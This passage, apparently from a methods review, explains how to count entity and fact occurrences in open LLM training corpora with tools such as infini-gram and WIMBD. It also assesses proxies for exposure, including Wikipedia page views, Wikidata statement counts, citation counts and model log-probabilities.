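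The main requirement is disk space. The index needs two bytes for each token and five for its position, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues built that index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. A count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, needs no graphics processor and takes about as long for a 1,000-token phrase as for a two-token phrase. Researchers can add counts from separate indexes if these use the same tokenizer and cover different documents, so someone with the annealing data can index it separately and add the results. Researchers can also use the positions to find and read the documents that contain a phrase.

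*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed structure called an FM-index, which is common in genetics. For each row of the sorted list, the index stores the character just before that row's text. To find "Peru", a program starts with the rows that begin with "u" and finds which have an "r" in front. Those lead to the rows that begin with "ru", and two more steps lead to "eru" and "Peru". The index keeps only every 32nd position and recomputes the others as needed. It takes up 44% as much space as the text, while Xu and colleagues put the original infini-gram at about six times the size of the text. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for very short strings and 8 to 25 seconds for 1,000-character strings in two of the larger corpora.

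Infini-gram mini searches raw text without a tokenizer. This avoids some of the errors described below, but a search for "Peru" will also match the start of "Perugia" and "Peruvian". The tool can count a string or retrieve the documents that contain it, but it cannot search for two names together. To count a pair, a researcher would have to retrieve the documents that contain the rarer name and search them for the other.

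What's In My Big Data (Elazar et al., 2024) uses the search engine ElasticSearch to count the documents in a corpus that contain a given term, or both of two terms. However, language models are trained on fixed-length sequences, not whole documents. If a long report mentions Lyon only on its first page and France only on its thirtieth, it is counted as containing both terms, but they may never appear in the same training sequence.

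Merullo and colleagues got their sequence counts for the OLMo models using batch search, a tool they wrote. It scans the reconstructed training data for a list of names and records where each one appears. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 names took roughly a day on 900 processors. Batch search can give the exposure at any point in training, which an index of the finished corpus cannot do.

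For the final OLMo checkpoint, Merullo and colleagues compared the pair counts from batch search with those from What's In My Big Data. The correlation was 0.99, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94. If the line was fitted to raw counts, a sequence count is about 6% lower than a document count, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to documents that are longer than a sequence. The difference might be larger if batch search didn't also overcount some pairs. Sequences often hold several short documents end to end, so it can count two names that come from unrelated documents. The most frequent pairs also dominate a line fitted to raw counts, so the agreement could be looser for rare pairs. Still, a document count should be good enough for most probe studies, and batch search is worth running mainly when a study compares checkpoints.

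### Models and indexes in late 2026

These combinations of model and index appear in recent studies.

| Models | Corpus | Search tools | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J | The Pile | infini-gram, infini-gram mini, What's In My Big Data | Some Pythia models used a deduplicated version |
| OLMo 1B (0724) and 7B (0424) | Dolma | infini-gram, What's In My Big Data, batch search | The infini-gram index uses the Llama 2 tokenizer |
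| OLMo 2, up to 13B | OLMo-mix-1124 | infini-gram | No annealing data |
| LLaMA 65B | RedPajama | infini-gram | A public reconstruction, not the original corpus |

Zhong and colleagues also used an infini-gram index for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, which they describe as holding 6.1 trillion tokens. Rohweder and colleagues counted names in the training data of OLMo 3, the next generation, as did Tighidet and colleagues. Infini-gram mini also covers the web corpus DCLM-baseline and three web crawls from early 2025, and counts from these could serve as a rough measure of exposure on the web in general.

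Public indexes can also disappear. In June 2024, infini-gram's maintainers announced a new Dolma index in the project's changelog and gave users about ten days' notice before deprecating the older one. Researchers should therefore save their raw counts with the index name and the date. If a corpus has no public index, the open-source library tokengrams can build one from tokenized files.

### Aliases and spellings

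Wikipedia's redirect pages and Wikidata's alias lists are good sources of alternative names, but each name needs checking because it may have other meanings. "Rangoon" is the older name of Yangon, the largest city in Myanmar, but it also appears in "crab rangoon", a fried dumpling. "Lyon" is a city and a surname. A simple check is to read 50 random hits. If 40 of them refer to the right entity, multiplying the count by 0.8 gives a better estimate, and if only five do, dropping the alias is probably best. Adding the counts for "United States" and "United States of America" would count every mention of the longer name twice, because it contains the shorter one.

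Each alias can then take several written forms. Infini-gram tokenizes a query before searching, and most tokenizers treat "Yangon" at the start of a line differently from "Yangon" after a space. Capitalization also changes the tokens. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well word counts alone could answer medical exam questions. They searched for each diagnosis and symptom as written, in lower case and with a capital first letter, each with and without a leading space, which usually gave four distinct forms. Lower-case forms make sense for diseases, but searching for country names in lower case would also count "turkey" the bird and "china" the porcelain.

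Searching for a single spelling of a paper's title can miss many occurrences. Zhong and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 32B index for each paper's title together with its first author's name. Among the 134 papers with more than 4,096 citations, the mean count was 661 when they capitalized only the first word of the title and 18 when they capitalized every word. In RedPajama, the same change lowered the mean from 85 to 2.

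Zhong and colleagues concluded that infini-gram counts are too unstable to measure prevalence. Their results support the narrower conclusion that counting one spelling is not enough. Each query used a single title format, and adding the counts for the two formats would have removed most of the difference. The query also required the author's full name, as in "Ashish Vaswani", while reference lists often give only initials, so both formats probably missed many citations of the work in other papers.

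### Limits on combined queries

Infini-gram lets users join names with OR and connect these groups with AND, so a researcher can search for a pair under several aliases. Jia and colleagues reported three limits on such queries. Each group could hold at most four names, and names from different groups had to appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If any group occurred more than 500,000 times, the tool returned an estimate of the joint count, not an exact one.

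In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page still listed 500,000 as the highest threshold, but the default was 50,000. Unless the user changes the setting, the API therefore starts estimating at a tenth of the frequency that Jia and colleagues reported. The other two limits may have changed, which can be checked with one query that has five names in a group and another that has a window of more than 1,000 tokens.

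The threshold matters a lot for a dataset about cities and countries. "Multiple sclerosis" occurs about 1.6 million times in RedPajama, and the names of large countries are surely far more common, so almost any pair count that includes such a country will be an estimate. That estimate can be badly wrong. According to the documentation, even a query as ordinary as "birds AND oil" may return zero. A safer method is to run the index locally, retrieve every document that mentions the city, and search those documents for the country. This takes longer, but it gives an exact document count and lets the researcher read the text.

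### Counting one fact under two names each

In the statement "Yangon is a city in Myanmar", the subject is also known as Rangoon and the object as Burma, so the full query for the pair is "(Yangon OR Rangoon) AND (Myanmar OR Burma)". Adding a leading-space version of each name brings each group to four terms, which is infini-gram's reported limit. With a third name in either group, the researcher would have to split the query and combine the results.

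If the counts are of documents, adding the results is wrong, because a document that uses both "Yangon" and "Rangoon" would count twice. Inclusion and exclusion corrects this by subtracting the overlap. The numbers below are constructed for illustration. Suppose that 40,000 documents contain "Yangon", 30,000 contain "Rangoon" and 8,000 contain both. The subject count is then

40,000 + 30,000 − 8,000 = 62,000.

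If 600,000 documents contain "Myanmar", 350,000 contain "Burma" and 150,000 contain both, the object count is 800,000 by the same rule.

The pair count uses the rule twice. In each row of the next table, the last column is the sum of the first two counts minus the third.

| Documents that contain | and "Myanmar" | and "Burma" | and both | and at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yangon" | 30,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
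| "Rangoon" | 9,000 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| "Yangon" and "Rangoon" | 6,500 | 6,000 | 5,500 | 7,000 |

The documents with either name for the city and either name for the country then number

32,000 + 20,000 − 7,000 = 45,000.

Searching only for "Yangon" and "Myanmar" would have found 30,000 and missed a third of the pair's exposure. Adding the four simple pair counts would have given 69,000, which is 53% too high.

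The fact needs 15 counts: three for the subject, three for the object and nine for the pair. If each takes 30 milliseconds, as Nik Khah reports for sentence queries, 2,000 statements take about 15 minutes. The number of counts grows quickly with more aliases, since three names on each side would need 49 for the pair alone.

This arithmetic is exact only for document counts. As Jia and colleagues note, infini-gram counts occurrences, so a document that mentions Yangon ten times adds ten to the total. No position can be both "Yangon" and "Rangoon", so researchers should simply add the occurrence counts for the two names. For pairs, Jia and colleagues applied inclusion and exclusion to infini-gram's counts, but the result can only be approximate. The window in infini-gram applies to the distance between adjacent groups, so a query with three groups can span more text than a query with two. Before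 relying on the method, a researcher could check its results against a hand count on a few hundred documents.

### Zeros

A count of zero can mean that the corpus does not contain the text, that it contains the text in another form, or that the query failed. Truth-probe datasets produce many zeros because false statements usually pair unrelated names. Dropping zero-count items as probable errors, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would mostly remove false statements.

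Failed queries are the easiest to catch. An index that is offline or refusing requests may return nothing, which a careless script will save as zero. Nik Khah began every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded the batch if that phrase returned zero. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page warns that some requests will fail and advises users to retry them. The script should also record failed queries as missing rather than zero.

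Sampling can produce a false zero when both words are common. If "birds" and "oil" each occur more often than the threshold, a joint count of zero is much more likely to result from the sampling than from the words never occurring together in the corpus. The researcher can raise the threshold and repeat the query, or search the documents directly.

The remaining false zeros come from wording. In RedPajama, Jia and colleagues found "myasthenia gravis", a disease that weakens the muscles, near "muscle weakness" almost 50,000 times and near "drooping eyelid" 347 times, but never near "diminished motor strength". That phrase also had a count of zero with each of the four other diagnoses in the question, including multiple sclerosis, probably because almost nobody writes it. When a term has a count of zero with every partner, the cause may be the term's wording rather than a lack of exposure.

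Adding synonyms sometimes fixes such zeros. In another question, "throbbing headache" never occurred near the correct diagnosis, "hypertensive emergency". After Jia and colleagues added "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache", the correct answer rose from fourth to first in the count-based ranking. In a third question, adding three synonyms for "hypertension" produced no new matches for the correct diagnosis but increased the counts for wrong answers. Researchers building a truth-probe dataset should use the same rules for adding aliases to true and false statements, because an uneven search could create the imbalance they want to remove.

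### Other errors

The count for an exact sentence is a lower limit on exposure. A reworded sentence conveys the same fact but does not match, and neither does a copy with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place. Longer texts are more likely to contain such differences. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from novels one word at a time and found that most kept their counts up to 40 words. A few dropped sharply after about 25 words, and one reached zero by the tenth word. A paragraph of 140 words usually returned zero. Statements such as "Lyon is a city in France" are short enough to avoid most of this problem, but the search should omit the final period, which would exclude sentences that continue after "France".

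A made-up sentence may also appear in the corpus. Nik Khah changed a word in each of twelve famous lines to create sentences the models had not seen, but two of the new lines were already in the corpus because other people had written the same variants. A researcher who wants false statements with a sentence count of zero has to check each one.

Mismatched tokenizers cause a less obvious error. Most users send infini-gram ordinary text, which it tokenizes in the same way as the index. It also accepts lists of token numbers, and a researcher might send those from the model under study, which stand for different text if the index uses another tokenizer. Implausible counts, such as zero for "France", are a sign of this error. Liu and colleagues built two indexes of the Pile, one with the Llama 2 tokenizer and one with GPT-J's. Running the same names through both would show how much the choice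 of tokenizer affects the counts.

Ambiguous names are the main cause of counts that are too high. "Georgia" is both a country and an American state, and searching for a different spelling doesn't separate them. Ambiguity inflates the pair count less, because a document that mentions both Tbilisi and Georgia is almost certainly about the country. For single names, one can correct the count using a sample of hits, as for Rangoon, or use an entity linker, as Kandpal and colleagues did. A linker uses the surrounding text to choose between meanings, but it makes mistakes and takes far more computing than a search.

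### Taking logarithms

Raw counts are too uneven to use directly in most analyses. In Zhong and colleagues' most cited group, the mean count was 661 but the median was 4.5. A single paper had 37,453 matches, more than 40% of the group's total.

The usual remedy is to replace each count c with log(1 + c). Adding 1 keeps zero counts in the data, since log(0) is undefined and log(1) is 0. With natural logarithms, a count of 10 becomes 2.4, 1,000 becomes 6.9 and 1 million becomes 13.8. Each tenfold increase then adds about the same amount, which fits the evidence that accuracy rises with the order of magnitude of exposure.

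The logarithm also changes which errors matter. In the Yangon example, the correct pair count of 45,000 becomes 10.7, the incomplete count of 30,000 becomes 10.3, and the inflated count of 69,000 becomes 11.1, so neither error changes the statement's value much. A false zero would change it from 10.7 to 0. Checking zeros is therefore more useful than adding a fourth alias for a famous city.

An error that multiplies every count by the same factor does little harm. If exact matching finds half of the mentions of every pair, the logarithms of all counts except those near zero fall by about 0.7, and the differences between them stay the same. Errors are harmful when they differ between true and false statements. For example, if the true objects in a dataset are countries with several common names and the false objects are countries with only one, a search without aliases would undercount the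 true pairs more than the false ones. The two groups could then seem to have equal exposure even though the true pairs are more common. To check for this, a researcher can draw 50 true and 50 false statements, read a sample of documents for each, and compare the share of mentions that the queries missed in each group.

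## Page views and other outside measures of popularity

Developers of most widely used models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot count how often something appears in it. They can count in a similar open corpus, or they can use a proxy for how well known each thing is, such as its Wikipedia page views. Proxies are popular because they are quick to collect and need no corpus, but few studies have tested their accuracy, and the most favorable figure overstates it.

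### Collecting page views

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) made page views the usual proxy for pretraining exposure. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions about facts in Wikidata and includes the monthly page views of each subject's Wikipedia article. The reasoning is that people tend to write about what they look up, so a subject whose article is read often is probably mentioned often too. The measure is free, covers millions of entities and does not depend on any model. Cheang and colleagues used it for their baseline.

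To collect page views, a researcher first matches each entity to an article. Wikidata entries link to their articles, but a bare name may lead to the wrong page. On English Wikipedia, for example, "Springfield" opens a list of places. Wikimedia records each view under the title the reader requested. Views of "Rangoon", which redirects to "Yangon", don't count toward "Yangon", and views of "Kyiv" from before the article was renamed are listed under "Kiev". Adding up the views of all redirects and former titles fixes both problems. The language edition matters too, since English page views would probably be a poor guide to how much the Polish models in Brzezinka's study have learned about Polish athletes.

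The next step is to exclude bots, which hide differences in popularity among obscure subjects. If crawlers load every article 300 times a month, they double the count for a village with 300 human views but barely change the count for Paris. Wikimedia's page-view service can return human traffic alone, and *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* uses these filtered counts.

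The window for counting page views should end at the model's training cutoff, because later interest can't have affected the training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses views from July 2015, when the records begin, to December 2024, the cutoff for the models it studies. It gives Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity can rise after the cutoff.

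That window has 114 months, and the choice between mean and median can matter. If a person's article gets 2,000 views in an ordinary month and 1 million in the month of their death, the mean is about 10,750 and the median is 2,000. Neither is clearly right, since a death also produces many news articles that may end up in training data. A researcher can easily run the analysis with both and see whether the result changes.

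### How closely page views follow exposure

Mozafari and colleagues tested page views directly against exposure. They used infini-gram to index all three stages of OLMo 3's training data (pretraining, mid-training and a long-context stage), so their counts include the kind of late-stage text missing from the OLMo 2 index. The data contain 7.4 trillion tokens, and indexing them took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each.

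Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove aliases that could also refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States. An entity's exposure is the number of times its name and remaining aliases occur in the data. Within each type, they kept the 200 entities with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000. They limited the sample because another part of the study asked models to compare entities in pairs. Comparing all 5,000 entities of each type would have taken about 750 million prompts, while comparing 400 of each took 4.8 million.

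The Spearman correlations between page views and exposure were as follows.

| Type | All 400 | 200 least exposed | 200 most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.557 |
| Locations | 0.826 | −0.022 | 0.701 |
| Organizations | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| Works of art | 0.713 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| Products | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.343 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

Mozafari and colleagues describe the overall correlation of 0.755 as strong, but much of it comes from the design of the sample, which leaves out the middle 92% of entities, where page views would be least useful for telling entities apart. If page views separated the top and bottom groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the Spearman correlation would still be about 0.75. With the 400 entities ranked from 1 to 400, the group averages are 100.5 and 300.5, each 100 away from the overall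 average. The covariance between the two rankings is then 100² = 10,000, the variance of each ranking is (400² − 1) / 12 ≈ 13,333, and the correlation is 10,000 / 13,333 ≈ 0.75.

A sample from the full range would give a lower correlation. If the logarithms of page views and exposure followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of a little over 0.5 among all 5,000 entities would be enough to produce 0.755 in a sample of the top and bottom 4%. Real counts don't fit that distribution exactly, so this estimate is rough, but 0.5 is a better guess than 0.755 for a dataset that covers the whole range.

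The correlations among the least exposed entities may understate how well page views track exposure. The 200 least exposed of the 5,000 entities may differ by only a few mentions, which is too little variation for any measure to correlate strongly with exposure. Some of these entities may also lack a Wikipedia article, and Mozafari and colleagues don't report how many. Still, when the OLMo models judged which of two entities was more popular, the resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.3 with exposure in this group, so page views missed some real differences.

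Among the most exposed entities, how well page views track exposure depends heavily on entity type. They track it fairly well for locations and people, which helps a truth probe on cities and countries, but poorly for works of art. Errors in the exposure counts may partly explain the poor match for art. Titles of films and paintings are often ordinary words, and a search for a film called "Home" would mostly find other uses of the word. As Mozafari and colleagues describe it, GPT-4.1 checked the aliases for this problem but not the main names. Choosing the 200 highest counts would then favor works with ambiguous titles.

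### Lower correlations in a graph of facts

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* examines how updating one fact in a model damages others, and it reports much lower correlations between measures of popularity. Its main measure is in-degree, the number of facts in a graph that have a given entity as their object. The graph contains 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, and the United States has the highest in-degree. The paper checks in-degree against total page views in 2024 and against text frequency, the number of times an entity's name appears in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles.

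| Measures compared | Spearman | Pearson, on logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree and text frequency | 0.308 | 0.413 |
| In-degree and page views | 0.235 | 0.260 |
| Page views and text frequency | 0.351 | 0.335 |

The last row is closest to what Mozafari and colleagues measured, but its Spearman correlation is less than half of their 0.755. Their sampling of extremes may explain the difference between 0.755 and about 0.5. The range of entities probably explains some of the rest, because the comparison above includes only the 35,868 entities with all three measures above zero, about 60% of those matched to Wikidata. The excluded entities would mostly rank low on every measure, so including them would probably raise the correlations.

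Counting in a small sample also adds noise. The Wikipedia sample holds about 100 million tokens, and OLMo 3's training data are 74,000 times as large. The sample covers roughly 3% of English Wikipedia's articles, so a town with 30 mentions in the whole encyclopedia would appear about once, and its count could easily be 0 or 3. Some counts look wrong. The sports network ESPN is the object of at least 15 facts in the graph but appears only once in the sampled text. That seems too few for 200,000 articles, so the search may have missed most of its mentions. Dell Technologies also appears only once, perhaps because most articles just say "Dell".

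The measures would disagree somewhat even with perfect data, because they capture different things. Text frequency reflects what people write about, page views reflect what they look up, and in-degree reflects which answers recur in a database. For example, a country is the answer to many questions, while a celebrity whose article gets millions of views may be the answer to very few. In-degree in this graph also depends on a language model, because a DeepSeek model proposed the facts before the researchers checked them against Wikidata. Entities that this model can state many correct facts about may therefore have a higher in-degree than they would in a graph built by hand.

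Based on both studies, I estimate that the correlation between page views and exposure is roughly 0.5 across a wide range of entities and lower within a narrow range. At 0.5, page views account for only about a quarter of the variation in exposure ranks, so adjusting for them could leave much of the confounding in place.

### Statement counts and composite scores

Another proxy is the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity. In *Beyond Questions*, 62% of entities have fewer than 20 statements, 33% have 20 to 49, and 5% have 50 or more. GPT-5.4's recall is 0.34 in both lower groups and 0.47 in the top group. Either exposure makes little difference to this model below the top 5%, or statement counts don't track exposure there. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't compare statement counts with a corpus. It also excludes entities with fewer than 10 statements,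 which removes much of the long tail.

Statement counts depend on how volunteers and automated imports fill in the database. A footballer may have a statement for every club he played for, and one bulk import can give thousands of obscure entities similar entries. Comparing counts within a single type of entity should therefore be more reliable than comparing a footballer with a village.

A composite score might average out some of these quirks. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined seven statistics about each entity: page views, site links, neighbors in the knowledge graph, identifiers in other databases, article length, statements and references. They took the logarithm of each and used an automated tool to fit a model that predicts how well language models know the entity. They calibrated it on 51,000 scored answers from 34 language models and used the fitted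 model to weight the statistics.

These weights make the score unsuitable for controlling for exposure, because they reflect whatever predicts correct answers, not just exposure. If a probe study labels examples by whether the model answered correctly, adjusting for this score means adjusting for a prediction of the label, which could remove real differences in knowledge along with the confounding. Equal weights, or weights fitted to counts from an open corpus, would avoid this problem.

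Robertson and colleagues validated the score only as part of an estimate of question difficulty, which also uses the type of entity and the facts requested. This estimate had a Spearman correlation of −0.403 with question scores, which supports using it to measure difficulty but provides no evidence about exposure. The page views also run from 2017 to 2025, past the December 2023 knowledge cutoffs of several models in the study.

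### Citation counts

For scientific papers, Zhong and colleagues used citation counts. When the question is who wrote a paper, these have an advantage over page views, because a reference list usually prints the title and authors together. Each citation in the training data therefore usually links the paper to its authors. The advantage is smaller for later authors, since many reference styles shorten long author lists. This may partly explain why, among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time.

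Zhong and colleagues argue that citations are also steadier than other measures. The number of Google results depends on how distinctive a title is. A search for the title "Is this tragic or comic" and its author, H. White, returned 49.3 million results, although the paper has no citations. Infini-gram counts change with the capitalization of the title. A citation count comes from a database and doesn't depend on how anyone words a query.

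A steady measure can still be a poor guide to exposure. To check the accuracy of citation counts, Zhong and colleagues compared them with Google results and infini-gram counts for a sample of 6,048 papers, even though they consider both of those too unstable to use as proxies. They report statistics for 13 groups of papers sorted by citations, but they do not report a correlation across individual papers.

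In the OLMo 2 index, the mean count rises with citations, from 0.02 for papers with at most two citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096. But a few papers account for most of each mean. The median is zero in every group except the highest. In every group up to 512 citations, at least three-quarters of the papers have a count of zero. In a second random sample, the mean for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations was 61, compared with 148 in the first.

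Google results show a similar pattern. Zhong and colleagues removed the papers with the most results in each group, about a fifth of the total, because outliers had hidden any trend. The mean number of results then stays near 3 in every group up to 128 citations, which covers 96% of the papers in their full dataset. Above 128 citations, it climbs to 282.

These comparisons support using citations as a coarse measure of exposure. A paper with 5,000 citations very probably has more exposure than one with five. Whether a paper with 100 citations has more than one with 20 remains untested, and an exposure control may depend on many such comparisons. Researchers could test this by adding up each paper's counts for several title formats and correlating the totals with citations across papers.

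Timing and field also affect citation counts. Zhong and colleagues collected their counts in September 2025 and acknowledge that a paper may have gained many of its citations after a model's training cutoff. Biology papers in their full dataset average 45 citations and mathematics papers 25, so the same count may reflect different amounts of exposure in the two fields.

### True and false statements about one subject

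Page views, statement counts and in-degree all describe one entity at a time, so the page views for Lyon are no help in comparing its true pairing with France and its false one with Peru. Adding the page views for France and Peru helps only partly, for a reason that becomes clear if we take logarithms of the earlier formula for pair counts:

log c_so = log c_s + log c_o + log L − log N.

Page views can serve as a proxy for the subject and object counts, c_s and c_o, but they contain no information about the lift, L, where true and false pairs usually differ most.

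In the invented corpus from earlier, Lyon and Peru appear together in 2,000 documents. If Lyon appears with France 20 times as often as chance predicts, those two share 400,000 documents, so the true pair is 200 times as common as the false one. France is mentioned 10 times as often as Peru, which accounts for a factor of 10, and lift accounts for the other factor of 20. Controlling perfectly for the popularity of both names would therefore still leave a twentyfold difference in pair exposure. If each city and country in a dataset appeared as often in true statements as in false ones, popularity would explain none of the average difference in log pair exposure between the two.

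Page views also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject. Robertson and colleagues point out that an album's artist is often better known than its record label, though both facts are assigned the album's page views. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* acknowledges a similar limitation, since in-degree measures how popular the object is, not how often the whole fact occurs.

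A study that needs to control for pair exposure should use pair counts from an open corpus, even when the model's own corpus is closed. Kandpal and colleagues showed that such counts agree among open corpora, while no comparable evidence supports page views. Their evidence covers only open corpora, and counts from a closed one may differ more, particularly for recent events.

### Choosing a proxy

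| Measure | Suitable for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Pair counts from an open corpus | Comparing true and false statements about one subject | Facts more recent than the corpus |
| Page views | Balancing famous and little-known people or places | Ranking obscure entities, or works of art |
| Wikidata statement counts | Sorting entities of one type into broad groups | Comparing entities of different types |
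| In-degree in a graph of facts | Measuring how often an entity is the answer in that graph | Replacing text frequency |
| Composite score fitted to model answers | Estimating how hard a question is | Controlling for exposure |
| Citation counts | Separating the most cited papers from rarely cited ones | Ranking papers with fewer than about 500 citations |

A researcher can test a proxy on their own dataset by counting how often about 200 of its entities appear in an open corpus and correlating those counts with the proxy. The entities should cover the same range of popularity as the dataset, because a proxy that separates Paris from a village may not rank two villages correctly. With 200 entities, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, precise enough to distinguish a moderately useful proxy from a nearly useless one.

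## Estimating familiarity from the model itself

A researcher with access to a model's weights can try to measure familiarity directly, without a corpus or a Wikipedia article for every name. In principle, familiarity is better to measure than exposure counts, because exposure can influence a probe only through the trace it leaves in the model. Controlling for that trace would remove the confounding even if the counts were unknown.

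Researchers have tried at least four model-based estimates of familiarity: the log-probability of an entity's name, the log-probability of a whole statement, the popularity judgments a model gives when prompted, and corpus counts predicted from its representations. Each tracks exposure only loosely, and some also track whether a statement is true, so adjusting for those is risky.

### The log-probability of a name

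A language model assigns every token a probability given the tokens before it. For a name made of the tokens t_1 to t_n, the mean token log-probability is

[log P(t_1) + log P(t_2 | t_1) + … + log P(t_n | t_1, …, t_{n−1})] / n.

The researcher runs the model on the name alone. The resulting score is negative, and a score closer to zero means the name is more predictable. For many models, the input should begin with a marker, which gives the first token something to follow. Without the marker, most software can't score the first token, so a one-token name such as "France" gets no score.

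Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used this measure to check that Wikipedia page views, their measure of popularity, reflect what models have learned. Their paper, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studies whether models pick famous wrong answers over obscure right ones in multiple-choice questions. In 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between page views and name log-probability ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. The paper reports a mean of 0.70, although the 22 values it lists average 0.67. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation was 0.51 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.85 at 32 billion, and it also rose with size in the other families.

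This validates one proxy against another, and neither against exposure. Abdallah and colleagues themselves leave a comparison with corpus frequency to future work. It is tempting to reason that page views follow exposure, that name log-probability follows page views, and that name log-probability must therefore follow exposure. But correlations don't chain that way. If one measure has correlations of a and b with two others, the correlation between those two can lie anywhere in the range

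ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.70 and b = 0.5 (the previous section's rough figure for page views and exposure), the range is −0.27 to 0.97. The low end is implausible, but the validation does little to rule out a weak correlation. The missing check is feasible. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for single words. It compares each word's negative log-probability in Pythia with the number of times the word's token sequence occurs in the training data up to a given checkpoint.

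Tokenization also affects the score. Suppose a one-token name has a log-probability of −9, while a three-token name has −9, −1 and −0.5 for its successive tokens. The last two values are high because few other names begin that way. The longer name is less probable, with a total of −10.5, but its mean of −3.5 makes it look far more familiar. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) avoids dividing by the number of tokens because this makes scores depend heavily on how each tokenizer splits the text.

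The number of tokens in a name is a clue to exposure. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and found that names the tokenizer keeps whole are more frequent on average than names it splits. Dividing the total by the token count can therefore favor rarer names. The undivided total avoids this, but it penalizes long official names such as "United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland". A researcher can compute both and see whether the ranking of entities changes.

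Both versions score only one spelling of a name, so aliases and ambiguous names cause the same problems as in corpus counts. A rare alias for Pelé, such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", will get a low score even if the model has learned a lot about him.

### The log-probability of a statement

The same sum over a whole statement s gives its log-probability, LP(s), and dividing by n gives the mean per token. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) uses both, and a compromise that divides LP(s) by ((5 + n)/6)^α, where the researcher chooses α to set how strongly to correct for length. Some correction is necessary because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A true statement about "France" and a false one about "Papua New Guinea" would differ in LP(s) partly because "Papua New Guinea" has more tokens.

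Dividing by length leaves the frequency of the words. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two equally long and equally fluent sentences, one about France and one about Tuvalu. The sentence about France will probably have the higher log-probability because "France" is the commoner word. The paper's remedy, a score called SLOR, subtracts the log-probability that the tokens would have if each were drawn on its own, ignoring context:

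SLOR(s) = [LP(s) − log p(t_1) − … − log p(t_n)] / n.

Here p(t) is token t's share of the corpus. SLOR suits its original purpose of measuring fluency, but it is a poor control for exposure. It subtracts the frequency of the names, which is what a study of entity exposure is meant to measure. The remaining score reflects how well the words go together, which in a factual statement depends partly on whether the statement is true.

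Length and word frequency both significantly affect model probabilities. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies corrected for both in the same way in every model, which they regard as a strong assumption. A correction that works for one model may remove too much or too little in another.

Plausibility is the hardest influence to remove. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence as the result of two steps, in which someone has a message to express and then puts it into words, with or without a grammatical error. The probability of the sentence s is then a sum over possible messages m and over g, which records whether the wording is grammatical:

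P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

The last factor, P(m), is the chance that someone would want to express the message, and it can outweigh grammar. GPT-2 gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. "Cordelia went to the store" should also have a lower probability than "He went to the store", though both are grammatical. In a truth-probe dataset, P(m) will usually be higher for the true statements, because people say that Lyon is in France much more often than they say it is in Peru.

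Larger models also seem to follow simple phrase counts less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models with scores based on five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 at 70 million parameters and 0.44 at 2.8 billion. For names, however, the correlation with page views rose with model size. The two results are compatible if larger models learn more about which entities are famous while relying less on exact phrases, but no study has tested both on the same items.

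### Sentences with known copy counts

Nik Khah most directly tests whether a sentence's log-probability reveals how often the model saw it. The test is whether a low loss (the negative of the mean log-probability) on a sentence shows that the sentence was in the training data. Sentences that were in the data, called members, are here 10 to 16 words long and come from the six novels mentioned earlier, with exact counts for OLMo 2 and Pythia.

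Nik Khah made non-members by replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and keeping the result only if the index returned zero copies. The first test used 162 members and 115 non-members. Of the non-members, 102 were made this way and 13 were sentences from the novels that already had a count of zero. Loss in OLMo-2 1B separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.60 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.64).

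If the separation came from exposure, it should grow with the number of copies. Members with 1 to 9 copies scored 0.66, those with 10 to 99 scored 0.59, and those with 100 to 999 scored 0.57. The intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that copy count made no detectable difference in this range. The 13 unedited sentences with a count of zero even had a lower median loss than the members.

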